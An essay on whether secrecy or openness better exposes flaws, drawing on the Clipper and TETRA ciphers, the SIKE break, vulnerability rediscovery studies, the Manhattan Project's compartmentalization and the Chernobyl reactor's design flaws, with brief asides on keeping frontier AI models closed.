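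Blaze circulated a paper about the flaw in April 1994, a year after the government announced Clipper. The flaw let users escape wiretaps but did not expose their calls to anyone else. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic design objective. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, partly because it needed special hardware just as encryption in software was becoming almost free.

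The public learned of the flaw because two organizations with reasons to suppress it chose not to. The NSA supplied the card, and Bell Laboratories managers defended Blaze's right to publish even though AT&T was selling a Clipper product.

### How Skipjack held up

The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. The cipher scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. Within a year, the cryptographers Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir used a new method to find a theoretical attack on a 31-round version. Nobody is known to have broken the full version in practice. The reviewers who had examined the cipher while it was secret were therefore right that it was sound, though its margin of safety was thinner than their 1993 report suggested.

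Skipjack is evidence that closed review can work, but the NSA put in an effort few organizations could match. According to Brickell and colleagues, dozens of people were assigned to break the cipher, and many spent at least a year on it. The NSA also brought in less experienced analysts because earlier approaches had not shaped their thinking, which is a sensible precaution against shared blind spots. The designers had used building blocks that went back more than forty years.

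The escrow system was also secret, but the NSA had designed it in a hurry. Time and effort may explain better than secrecy why Clipper's cipher held up and its escrow system did not. One good cipher is also weak evidence about the rest of the agency's work. In 2011, Blaze wrote that he believed Skipjack was the only cipher of its type that the NSA had ever released.

### Secret ciphers in police radios

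TETRA is a radio standard used by police forces in much of the world, as well as by armies, railways and power companies. The European standards institute ETSI developed it in the 1990s and published most of the specification, but kept the ciphers secret. To get them, manufacturers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and make their radios hard to take apart and copy.

TETRA's ciphers had been secret for more than two decades when *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) described five serious vulnerabilities, two of them critical. The three Dutch researchers had extracted three of the four main ciphers from a Motorola radio and its software.

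One critical vulnerability was in TEA1, a cipher that many infrastructure operators used. It officially had an 80-bit key, like Skipjack, but a hidden step cut this to 32 bits, leaving only about four billion possible keys. Zetter reports in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that a standard laptop could try them all in less than a minute.

The designers had shortened TEA1's key on purpose. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI body responsible for TETRA, told Zetter that export rules would not have allowed a stronger cipher. A separate group of cryptographers, some of whom worked for governments, designed TEA1. Murgatroyd said that the people on the main TETRA project learned of the shortened key only when the cipher was delivered. Manufacturers knew about it, but ETSI did not tell the public.

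The people who understood TEA1 already knew it was weak, so more reviewers from within that group would not have helped. Outside reviewers would probably have exposed the weakness at once. Meijer and colleagues considered it evident to anyone who knew the algorithm, and thought hostile governments had probably obtained the specification long before. If so, secrecy mostly hid the weakness from the customers whose messages were at risk.

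The other vulnerabilities are harder to blame on secret ciphers because, as Murgatroyd pointed out, they lay in the protocol, the public rules for how radios communicate. Meijer and colleagues agreed that researchers could have found one of the worst without seeing the ciphers, but suspected that the secrecy had put people off studying TETRA at all. That is plausible, since a researcher who can examine only part of a system is less likely to find something interesting. But very few people read OpenSSL closely either, though it was entirely open, so a lack of interest may also explain the delay.

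The other extracted ciphers have a better record. Murgatroyd said TEA2, which European police use, had not had a problem. TEA3 contains an odd component that British government cryptographers told Murgatroyd was harmless. Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, told Zetter it was very poorly designed, but he and his team could not see a way to exploit it.

ETSI designed new ciphers to replace the old ones and at first kept the new ones secret too. Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended this. When Zetter asked why ETSI didn't publish them anyway, Murgatroyd said, "I don't know." Later in 2023, ETSI decided to publish its TETRA ciphers.

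### An open contest that nearly missed a flaw

Publication does not guarantee that anyone will find a flaw quickly. NIST chose AES, the successor to DES, through an open international competition that ended in 2001. In 2016 it launched another for methods that could withstand future quantum computers. Entrants published their designs, and anyone could try to break them.

SIKE, one of the entries, used a method that cryptographers had proposed in 2011. SIKE survived three rounds of the contest, and in July 2022 NIST kept it as one of four candidates for further study. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke it. Their program recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

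Castryck and Decru relied on a theorem about curves that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The theorem was older than the idea behind SIKE, but it came from a branch of geometry that few of SIKE's reviewers knew well. Eleven years of public study had attracted many reviewers with much the same training. A secret agency that employed a geometer who knew this branch might have broken SIKE sooner, and outsiders would not have known.

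Still, Castryck and Decru broke SIKE before it could become a standard. The contest was designed to allow years for attacks before anyone had to depend on the winners. TEA1, by contrast, had been protecting infrastructure for about 25 years when its weakness became public.

### Does openness help attackers more?

Attackers can also study a published design. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under a standard model of software reliability.

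The model treats the search for bugs as random testing. Some bugs turn up often and others hardly ever. If a particular bug turns up at an average rate *r*, the chance that it is still undetected after *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). Testers find and remove the common bugs first, so progress slows as only rare ones remain. In a large system, and under certain assumptions, the combined effect after long testing is roughly

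failure rate = *K* / *t*

where *K* depends on how good the software was to begin with. In the simplest case, software needs about 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures. An attacker is just another tester, who will need about as long to find a flaw as the defenders have already spent looking.

Suppose closing the system makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders work under the same conditions, *t* hours of testing achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours would in the open system. More flaws remain, and someone with full access would find them at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. But attackers don't have full access and work λ times more slowly, so they find flaws at a rate of *K*/*t*, the same as in the open system. With λ = 10, for example, 10,000 hours of testing do the work of 1,000. An attacker then needs another 1,000 hours' worth of work to find a flaw,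 which takes 10,000 hours in the closed system.

Secrecy helps the defenders if it slows down only attackers, whose rate then falls to *K*/(λ*t*). A company might meet this condition because its own staff can see everything. Anderson replied that outside users who try early versions of commercial software soon do far more testing than the staff. If full access makes each employee 100 times as effective as an outsider, 50,000 outsiders can match a year of testing by 50 employees in about five weeks.

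This reply doesn't apply to an AI model that only its developer's staff can use. Opening such a model would add outside testing but remove the obstacle for attackers, so under Anderson's formula secrecy helps only if λ is larger than the factor by which openness would multiply total testing. If outsiders would do nine hours of useful work for every hour that employees do, secrecy helps only if it makes an attacker's job more than ten times harder. Nobody has measured either number for a frontier model, and an attacker who steals the model avoids the obstacle altogether.

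Anderson did not think real systems were perfectly symmetrical. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005), a later version of the argument, mentions that it dismayed people who had taken it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. The 2002 paper discusses several conditions that can break the symmetry.

The symmetry assumes that defenders fix what they find, but IBM reportedly used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems only the eighth time someone reported them. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months to repair a flaw before publication, and the company used all of that time to argue about which department was to blame. When a maker behaves like this, the threat of publicity can improve security more than another tester would. The symmetry can also fail if each user leaves the work of finding and reporting bugs to somebody else.

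After someone publishes a new kind of attack, it may be easy to search open code for places where the attack would work, but much slower to test a closed product for the same weakness. The easier search helps whichever side, attackers or defenders, searches first.

The model also leaves out differences between testers. As in bug bounties, newcomers may quickly find flaws that others have missed, which is a reason to let in more people. But attackers can also concentrate on one neglected component, while defenders have to protect every component.

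Very rare flaws favor attackers whether or not a system is open. Anderson imagined a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. Defenders who search for a million hours will find around 1,000 flaws, but the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is about 0.1%.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), provides a little evidence on how this balance works out in practice. Ablon and Bogart examined tools for exploiting security flaws that a private group had found and kept secret. They estimated that the flaws stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.5 years in open source software and 6.9 years in closed software, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result is consistent with Anderson's argument, but the sample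 was small, and the result is also consistent with a substantial advantage for either side.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends on whether someone else will find it. If attackers are likely to find the same flaw, the maker needs to fix it quickly. If they usually find different flaws, secrecy is less dangerous, but fixing each one also does less to stop them.

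Ablon and Bogart had data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They calculated the share of a stockpile that outsiders would find and make public in a given time if its owner regularly removed flaws that had become known. The median was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days. Over the full 14 years, outsiders had exposed about 40%.

Herr, Schneier and Morris found higher rates in *Taking Stock* (2017). They counted how many of 2,679 flaws in four software projects had been reported independently by at least two parties. Nearly all the flaws were of high or critical severity.

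| Software | Flaws | Found by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures depend heavily on how well a project keeps its records. Two parties found Heartbleed independently, but it doesn't count as a rediscovery in the OpenSSL data because the project credited only one of them. In an earlier version of the study, the rediscovery count for Chrome was too high because some of the duplicates were repeated reports from the same person or from Google's own automated tests.

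The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that any two parties had reported to the maker. Ablon and Bogart started with one group's private stockpile and checked whether the flaws later became public. The group had chosen flaws that were useful for attacks, which may be harder to find than the typical flaw reported for a bounty. Figures that the bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues fit this explanation. Researchers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one level down.

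Part of the gap comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated their yearly figure. It is for the median year and covers a whole stockpile, including flaws of uncertain status and flaws that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. They also estimated survival times for the 127 exploits with known starting dates that either remained secret or had been exposed by others. A quarter of those became public within about a year and a half, or roughly 17% a year, which is well within the range that Herr and colleagues found.

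Both studies probably miss many rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw once the maker has released a fix, so Herr and colleagues could usually see only duplicates reported before the fix. Neither study could count flaws that criminals or intelligence agencies found and kept to themselves. However, the studies may also have counted some duplicates that were not independent, because researchers watch where others are finding bugs and look in the same places.

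Even the lower figure matters to an organization that keeps several flaws secret. Suppose it keeps ten secret for a year, and others discover each one independently. If each flaw has a 5.76% chance of being found, the chance that someone finds at least one is 45%, and at 12.7% each, it is 74%.

These rates come from a time when people and fairly simple automated tools searched for flaws. If attackers and defenders now use similar AI models, the flaws they find will probably overlap more, and a secret flaw will stay secret for less time. That strengthens the case for fixing flaws quickly, although it is less clear that developers can patch an AI model as they would ordinary software.

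## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945

The NSA and ETSI kept their ciphers secret mainly from outsiders. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help, also kept secrets from its own staff. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, and most did not know what they were helping to make.

### Groves's rule and the exception at Los Alamos

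General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of the project in September 1942. He wrote in his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), that everyone understood his own part in the effort, "that, and nothing more". According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. A chemist who handled uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)* that staff had to call it "Tuballoy" or risk prison.

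Groves wanted to limit the damage any one spy could do, since people can't give away what they don't know. He also thought the rule made people more productive, because scientists who knew about the whole project would spend their time on other people's problems.

The main exception was Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Its director, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff heard about problems from across the laboratory. *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's official history (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), explains that the work needed physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers to solve problems that nobody could foresee. This is a serious difficulty for Groves's rule, because a manager can't limit staff to the information they need without knowing in advance what that information is.

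The Army accepted free discussion at Los Alamos partly because the staff lived on a remote mesa, which made it harder for secrets to spread through friends and colleagues elsewhere, though it did not stop spies. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a 1975 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled borrowing a car from his friend Klaus Fuchs, who was using it to take secrets to Santa Fe for the Soviet Union. Fuchs would have had less to pass on if he had known about only one small part of the bomb.

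Even at Los Alamos, the Army did not tell the young men with engineering ability whom it sent to run the laboratory's punch-card calculating machines what the numbers meant. In nine months they finished three problems. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to explain the work to them, and they finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. They also found a quick way to repair mistakes. An error on one card affected only nearby cards at first, so they could recalculate about ten cards instead of the full fifty.

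Feynman credited the improvement entirely to telling the workers what their work was for. But he had also just replaced a supervisor who, by his account, had been playing with the machines instead of supervising. Some of the improvement probably came from that change.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Factories at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split others. In a small amount of uranium, most of these neutrons escape. If 100 neutrons lead to only 90 in the next round, the reaction dies out. If they lead to 110, it grows very fast, because each round takes a tiny fraction of a second. Material that can only just keep a reaction going is called critical.

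The people who ran the chemical plant knew none of this. According to Feynman, senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and those below them did not know what they were doing at all. The danger was discovered because of a different problem. Los Alamos had sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 was in a sample, and Oak Ridge kept getting the measurements wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, wanted to go and see why, and he insisted when the Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place.

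Walking through the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, a uranium compound dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it wouldn't explode. The Army took the workers' alarm as proof that it should never have let any information reach them.

The Army had considered the risk of an accidental chain reaction. It knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and that the plant would never hold that much. But it didn't know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. A much smaller amount in water could therefore go critical and give everyone nearby a deadly dose of radiation.

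Oppenheimer told Segrè to inspect the whole plant and note where uranium might collect. At Los Alamos, one group calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. The physicist Robert Christy was supposed to deliver the results, but he caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead. He found things were worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through walls.

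The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff a set of safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules without understanding them. Someone who knows only that boxes must stand a certain distance apart has no reason to worry about the next room. He added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. Oppenheimer had suggested those words to him for a different problem. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

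Feynman then explained that too much uranium in one place was dangerous, that water increased the danger, and that cadmium absorbs neutrons. This was elementary at Los Alamos but new to his audience. The staff formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

When Feynman returned a few months later to check the new design, he couldn't read the blueprints. To find out what one symbol meant, he pointed to an example and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers, who had intended the plant to be safe if any one valve failed, traced the pipes and found that he had spotted a mistake. Feynman put this down to luck, but the design may also have had several such mistakes, which would have made a lucky guess more likely.

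Segrè found the danger at Oak Ridge because he was the first person known to have both understood the physics and seen the containers. The others had either the knowledge or the access, so more reviewers from either group would not have helped much. The same split can also arise between teams at an AI company.

### Checking Feynman's story

Feynman loved a good story and told this one thirty years after the event. Official records support parts of the background. *Chemistry and Metallurgy*, a chapter of the Los Alamos history, confirms that Los Alamos chemists dealt with Oak Ridge over how to measure uranium and how it had been processed. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* reports that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, though it may rely on his own account. Neither confirms the conversation about the green liquid or the colonel's five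 minutes at the window.

Feynman exaggerated the physics a little. He said a chain reaction in water needs a hundredth as much uranium, but modern safety tables put the minimum at roughly 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235, about a twenty-fifth of the Army's 20 kilograms. He also said the plant would have blown up if nobody had acted. A 1958 accident at Oak Ridge suggests a less dramatic outcome. Uranium solution drained into a drum by mistake and went critical, sending eight workers to the hospital, but all survived and the building was undamaged. Similar accidents elsewhere, however, have killed people.

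His account also makes Oak Ridge sound more ignorant than it was. According to *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor* (Snell and Weinberg, 1964), physicists there had a nuclear reactor running by November 1943. It went critical sooner than planned because they had overestimated how much uranium it needed. They understood chain reactions very well and worked only a few miles from the separation plants.

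Callihan (1985), in *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue*, wrote that he was "confident" that the designers of another Oak Ridge plant, K-25, had recognized the danger early and taken precautions against it. Callihan had worked on the problem at K-25 and was giving credit to its operators, and his letter cites no document from the design stage. But his account and Feynman's can both be true. K-25 separated uranium as a gas, while the liquids Feynman describes fit Y-12, where a different company did the chemistry. If so, one plant had planned for the danger and the other had not, as one would expect if the two could not share information.

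Accidents also happened among people who all knew the physics but had grown used to the risk. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents*, reviewed four accidents at Los Alamos between July 1945 and May 1946, two of them fatal. In the last, the physicist Louis Slotin, who had helped start the Oak Ridge reactor, was showing a colleague how to bring a plutonium core close to critical by lowering a metal shell over it by hand, and the shell slipped. Another colleague had joked that he would leave the room if Slotin meant to do it in two minutes, but nobody objected, because everyone trusted Slotin's judgment. Malenfant faults the managers for not introducing proper controls after the earlier accidents.

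### The end of Thin Man

Scientists at Los Alamos caught a flaw that would have ruined one of their two main bomb designs. The simplest way to make an atomic bomb is to fire one piece of material down a gun barrel into another, so that together they are well above the critical amount. Los Alamos planned to use this method for both uranium and plutonium, an artificial element made in reactors, and called the plutonium version Thin Man.

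A stray neutron can start the reaction while the pieces are still coming together, blowing them apart early with a small fraction of the intended force. The designers first worried about impurities such as boron and beryllium, which release neutrons when radiation from the plutonium hits them. *Chemistry and Metallurgy* records that plutonium for the gun had to be about a thousand times purer than uranium. The laboratory put up a dust-free building for the work, and by the summer of 1944 its chemists could see that they would succeed, though with great difficulty.

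In a reactor, some plutonium-239 absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split on their own and release neutrons. The early plutonium samples, made in particle accelerators, contained very little plutonium-240. When the first plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor reached Los Alamos in 1944, Segrè's group measured far more of these spontaneous splits than in the accelerator samples. Chemists had been working to remove other impurities, but they could not remove the plutonium-240 because it behaves almost exactly like plutonium-239 in chemical reactions.

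A rough calculation shows how bad the problem was. One gram of plutonium-240 has about 480 spontaneous splits a second. Six kilograms of plutonium with 1% of it, which is less plutonium than a gun would have needed, contains 60 grams and so has about 29,000 splits a second. A shell moving at 900 meters a second takes about a third of a millisecond to cover the last 30 centimeters, and in that time there would be

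29,000 × 0.00033 ≈ 10 splits

Any of the ten could set off the bomb too soon. No gun could be fast enough to prevent this, so in July 1944 the laboratory gave up Thin Man. It turned to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides much more quickly. Seth Neddermeyer had been studying this idea with a small group since 1943, although many colleagues doubted it would work. Los Alamos reorganized around it in August 1944 and tested a plutonium bomb the following July.

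Los Alamos found this flaw within months of getting plutonium from a reactor. The physicists who measured how often the plutonium split on its own worked in the same laboratory as the people designing the gun, and they knew what the plutonium was for. Under strict compartmentalization, a group told only to measure a property of a metal might have filed its result without knowing that it mattered. Publishing the project's work would probably not have sped up the discovery, because nobody outside the project had reactor plutonium to measure.

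News of the earlier problem, the light impurities, spread less easily. In November 1942 the head of the British atomic project told James Conant, one of the civilians overseeing the American project, that British physicists doubted plutonium would work in a bomb. Conant then asked the American laboratories and learned that scientists in Berkeley and Chicago already knew about the problem, though he had first heard of it from the British.

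### Xenon at Hanford

Physicists in Chicago worked out the basic design of the reactors that made plutonium for the bombs, and the chemical company DuPont engineered and built them at Hanford in Washington State. The uranium sat in tubes that ran through a block of graphite, and the physicists calculated that about 1,500 tubes would be enough. DuPont's engineers, led on this point by George Graves, insisted on room for 2,004, a third more, because they were used to chemical plants in which something unexpected nearly always went wrong. Many of the physicists considered the extra tubes a waste of time and money.

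The first reactor started up in late September 1944. After some hours it began to lose power, and by the next evening it had stopped. Several hours later it started to recover on its own, then faded again. The physicist John Wheeler had earlier worried that something produced in the reactor might absorb neutrons and "poison" it, and he used the timing to identify the cause. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, half of which turns into xenon-135 in just under seven hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely well. It builds up until the reaction stops, then decays by half about every nine hours, which lets the reaction begin again.

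With 1,500 tubes, the reactor could not have run at full power. The operators filled the extra tubes with uranium, which supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. Without the extra tubes, DuPont would have had to rebuild the reactor or design another, and plutonium would have arrived much later.

Nobody had found the flaw in advance, and outside reviewers probably wouldn't have either, because the effect appears only in a reactor that runs at high power for hours, and hardly anyone had one. DuPont's engineers only had to assume that there would be a flaw, without identifying it. For flaws that no reviewer can yet recognize, a margin of safety may be more useful than another round of review.

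The number of tubes is well documented, but accounts of who argued for them and why come largely from memory. Norman Hilberry, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, said in a 1965 interview in the Nuclear Museum's *Safety* collection that hardly anyone had written down the events leading up to the discovery of the xenon. Wheeler, also a physicist, had seen that some kind of poisoning was possible, but the popular story of practical engineers rescuing overconfident physicists leaves him out.

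### Did variety inside make up for the lack of outsiders?

*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a study of government secrecy, points out that the Manhattan Project employed most of the leading nuclear physicists and chemists in the United States, Britain and Canada, including refugees from Italy, Germany and Austria. Most secret programs lack this advantage. Few people outside the project could have contributed much, so excluding everyone else did less harm than it would have in an ordinary field. The staff were also varied. DuPont's engineers and Chicago's physicists had learned to expect different kinds of trouble, and in Littlewood and Miller's formula, such differences make a second reviewer valuable.

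Oak Ridge shows the limit of this advantage. It had chemists, engineers, Army officers and reactor physicists within a few miles of one another, a more varied group than most organizations could gather. But no one in the chemists' compartment knew how neutrons behave in water. When people in different compartments can't talk to each other, only the variety within each compartment matters, and Groves's rule kept that small.

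Keeping results from outsiders also left a German mistake uncorrected. German physicists measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, got too high a figure and gave up on using it in reactors. The Americans had measured it correctly but did not publish, so the Germans never saw a figure that might have made them check their own. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* suggests that German research would probably have gone much better if they had seen it. Historians disagree about how much the error mattered, since cost and a shortage of resources also held Germany back. Still, the case clearly shows how the same secrecy can both help and harm, since an unpublished result can't correct an enemy's mistakes or anyone else's.

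### Szilard against Groves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist in Chicago, had been among those who pressed hardest to keep the graphite result from Germany. He was also one of the fiercest critics of compartmentalization. These positions were consistent because he wanted to keep the project secret from the enemy while letting its own scientists share information with each other, much as they did at Los Alamos.

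*Los Alamos Science (1983)* reprints "What is wrong with us?", a memo Szilard wrote to colleagues on September 21, 1942, complaining about how slowly the project was moving. Groves had been in charge for only four days, so he can't have caused the problems it describes. Civilian officials had already begun to keep the laboratories apart. After the war, Szilard argued that compartmentalization had delayed the project by many months, because nobody could put together the facts held by people in different compartments.

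Dividing up the work seems to have caused delays. Hawkins and colleagues write that by late 1942 the lack of a single laboratory was seriously hampering even the first calculations for the bomb. *Chemistry and Metallurgy* describes how Los Alamos metallurgists sometimes had to wait for heat-resistant containers because other sites were slow to learn that the metallurgists' needs had changed. The project appointed a coordinator, Charles Thomas, to connect laboratories that would otherwise have been isolated. But some of these delays came from distance, not secrecy, and nobody has a reliable way to add them up.

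Szilard's total is therefore an assertion, more plausible for the early years than for the later ones. By 1944 the project's pace depended largely on how fast the factories could produce uranium and plutonium, so a scientist who lost a month might not have delayed the bomb at all. In 1941 and 1942, better communication could have led officials to build the factories sooner, and everything after that would have happened sooner too.

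Groves conceded part of the argument. He told a Senate committee in 1946 that scientists do better work the more they know about their own and related fields, and that compartmentalization perhaps kept some from doing their best work, but he thought military security was more important. In his 1962 memoir, he claimed that compartmentalization had improved efficiency. Neither he nor Szilard offered a comparison that could settle whether it helped or hindered the work.

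The two men may have been thinking about different people. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) stresses that Groves saw the scientists as only one of many essential parts of the project. Tens of thousands of construction workers and machine operators could do their jobs without knowing about the bomb, but that doesn't mean a physicist could, or a chemist whose solution might go critical.

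Groves also answered Szilard more personally. In an interview held by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled Conant warning that Szilard would be trouble because Szilard wanted scientists to run the project and resented the officials who did. That may have been true, but it doesn't affect whether Szilard was right about the delays.

### Kantrowitz and "cherished errors"

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineer who had run a large research laboratory, made a broader case against secrecy. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished errors", which powerful people want to keep for money, politics or prestige. He argued that in open science a critic can attack a cherished error in a journal or at a public meeting, but in a secret project the critic has to win inside the organization, where the outcome depends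 on political strength even if everyone uses technical language.

Kantrowitz thought this mattered most for ambitious projects, because they involve more unexpected mistakes than small improvements do. He proposed keeping secret programs but adding small, unclassified research programs alongside them, so that the public would have some independent knowledge with which to judge the secret work.

The atomic bomb was an extremely ambitious project, and it worked. Thin Man seems a good candidate for a cherished error because the laboratory had spent more than a year on it, but Oppenheimer dropped it soon after the measurements came in. Kantrowitz anticipated the success of the bomb project as an objection, and argued that scientists who joined new organizations at the start of the war brought the habits of open science with them, and that secrecy takes time to corrupt an institution. He was "convinced"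 that the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with an old and well-developed system of secrecy.

This may be right, but Kantrowitz gave no evidence for it, and it means that the Manhattan Project can't count against his theory. A better test would be a program that had been secret for decades. The NSA had worked in secret for about forty years when it offered the Skipjack cipher to the public, and the cipher was sound. Kantrowitz had cited the NSA in support of his theory. The agency had objected to open research on codes because a few mathematicians might reveal weaknesses that foreign governments had missed, and he asked whether the NSA might be missing things too. But in one important case, the agency had known since the 1970s about a powerful method for breaking ciphers that academics didn't publish until around 1990. Kantrowitz acknowledged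 his own bias, noting that researchers tend to favor openness because they make their careers by publishing.

His description of how secret projects settle disputes does fit Oak Ridge, if Feynman remembered the episode correctly. The question was whether plant workers could be safe without understanding neutrons. The workers couldn't argue their own case because they didn't know there was anything to argue about. A colonel decided in five minutes to inform them, after Feynman, a young man with no rank, told him that Los Alamos would otherwise refuse responsibility for the plant's safety. Feynman had a good argument, but he also had Oppenheimer's support.

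## The reactor flaw kept from Chernobyl's operators

At Oak Ridge, nobody who knew how neutrons behave in water had seen how the plant stored its uranium. Before the Chernobyl disaster, by contrast, Soviet engineers had found dangerous flaws in the reactor's design and had measured one of them on the reactor that later exploded, but its operators still didn't understand the danger.

Early on April 26, 1986, an operator at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the button that should have shut down reactor 4. Instead, its power surged, and the reactor exploded within seconds. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders died, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people.

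Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote two accounts of the accident. The *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna and stressed the operators' violations of the rules. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) moved much of the blame to the reactor's design and the organizations behind it. It reprints two Soviet investigations from 1991, one led by Nikolai Shteynberg for the nuclear regulator and the other involving the heads of the institutes responsible for the reactor. The two groups had different interests but agreed on the main flaws, so their findings on those flaws are fairly reliable.

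### Two flaws in the reactor

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. Like the reactors at Hanford, they held uranium in tubes that ran through a large block of graphite, which slowed the neutrons. Water flowing through the tubes carried off heat and absorbed some neutrons.

Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs fewer neutrons, so when the water boiled, more neutrons were left to split uranium. This could raise the reactor's power, and the extra power made more steam. Near full power, other effects in the hot fuel kept this loop in check, but below about 20% of full power they did not.

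The size of the effect matters because people can control a reactor only while the reaction depends on delayed neutrons. These make up less than 1% of the neutrons and typically appear some seconds after the rest. Physicists call their share β. A disturbance larger than β lets the reaction grow without them, far too fast for anyone to stop it. The RBMK's designers had calculated that if the reactor lost its cooling water, the reaction would speed up at first and then die out. But with partly used fuel, losing the water would have added about 5β.

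The second flaw was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons. Most of the 211 rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator raised a rod all the way, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod started back down, the graphite pushed this water out of the way, and the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up. The rods moved at 0.4 meters a second, so it took them about

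1.25 / 0.4 ≈ 3 seconds

to travel that distance, and 18 seconds to go all the way in. If most of the rods started from the top, an emergency shutdown could begin by raising the power.

The danger depended on how much the rods were already absorbing. Operators expressed this margin as a number of fully inserted rods and had to shut the reactor down if it fell to 15. After the accident, researchers calculated what the emergency button would have done at different margins.

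| Margin, in rods | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Strongly slows the reaction |
| About 15 | Slows it by less than β in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Speeds it up for the first eight seconds |

On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it spun down. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts, but the power unexpectedly fell almost to zero. Xenon built up, as it had at Hanford, and the operators withdrew nearly all the rods to get back to just 200 megawatts. That left a margin of about eight rods. The operators probably didn't know the figure, because the computer that calculated it was 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so. Three seconds after one of them pressed the shutdown button, the instruments registered a runaway power increase.

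Nobody has established why the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, or exactly what started the surge. The pumps were slowing down, which also produced more steam. Three computer models in the 1991 investigations put peak power at 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed. The IAEA advisers concluded that the rods were probably decisive, but added that it hardly mattered whether they were, since a flaw that could have destroyed the reactor should not have been there.

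### Warnings from 1975 to 1984

The steam effect was known within the industry. Measurements at the first RBMK, in Leningrad, and later at Chernobyl's first two reactors showed it rising to about 5β as the fuel aged. Shteynberg's commission found that the designers, the plants and the regulator had all failed to take these figures seriously.

On November 30, 1975, an accident at the Leningrad reactor destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel, but by May 1976 a commission set up by the ministry that had developed the RBMK understood that the design was at fault. The commission called for new calculations of the steam effect and stressed the need for a fast shutdown. The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the reactor's physics, wanted an additional, quicker shutdown system. The ministries switched to slightly more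 enriched fuel and added better automatic controls, but the quicker shutdown system came only after Chernobyl. According to Shteynberg's commission, nobody told the people in charge of running RBMK plants what had really caused the Leningrad accident.

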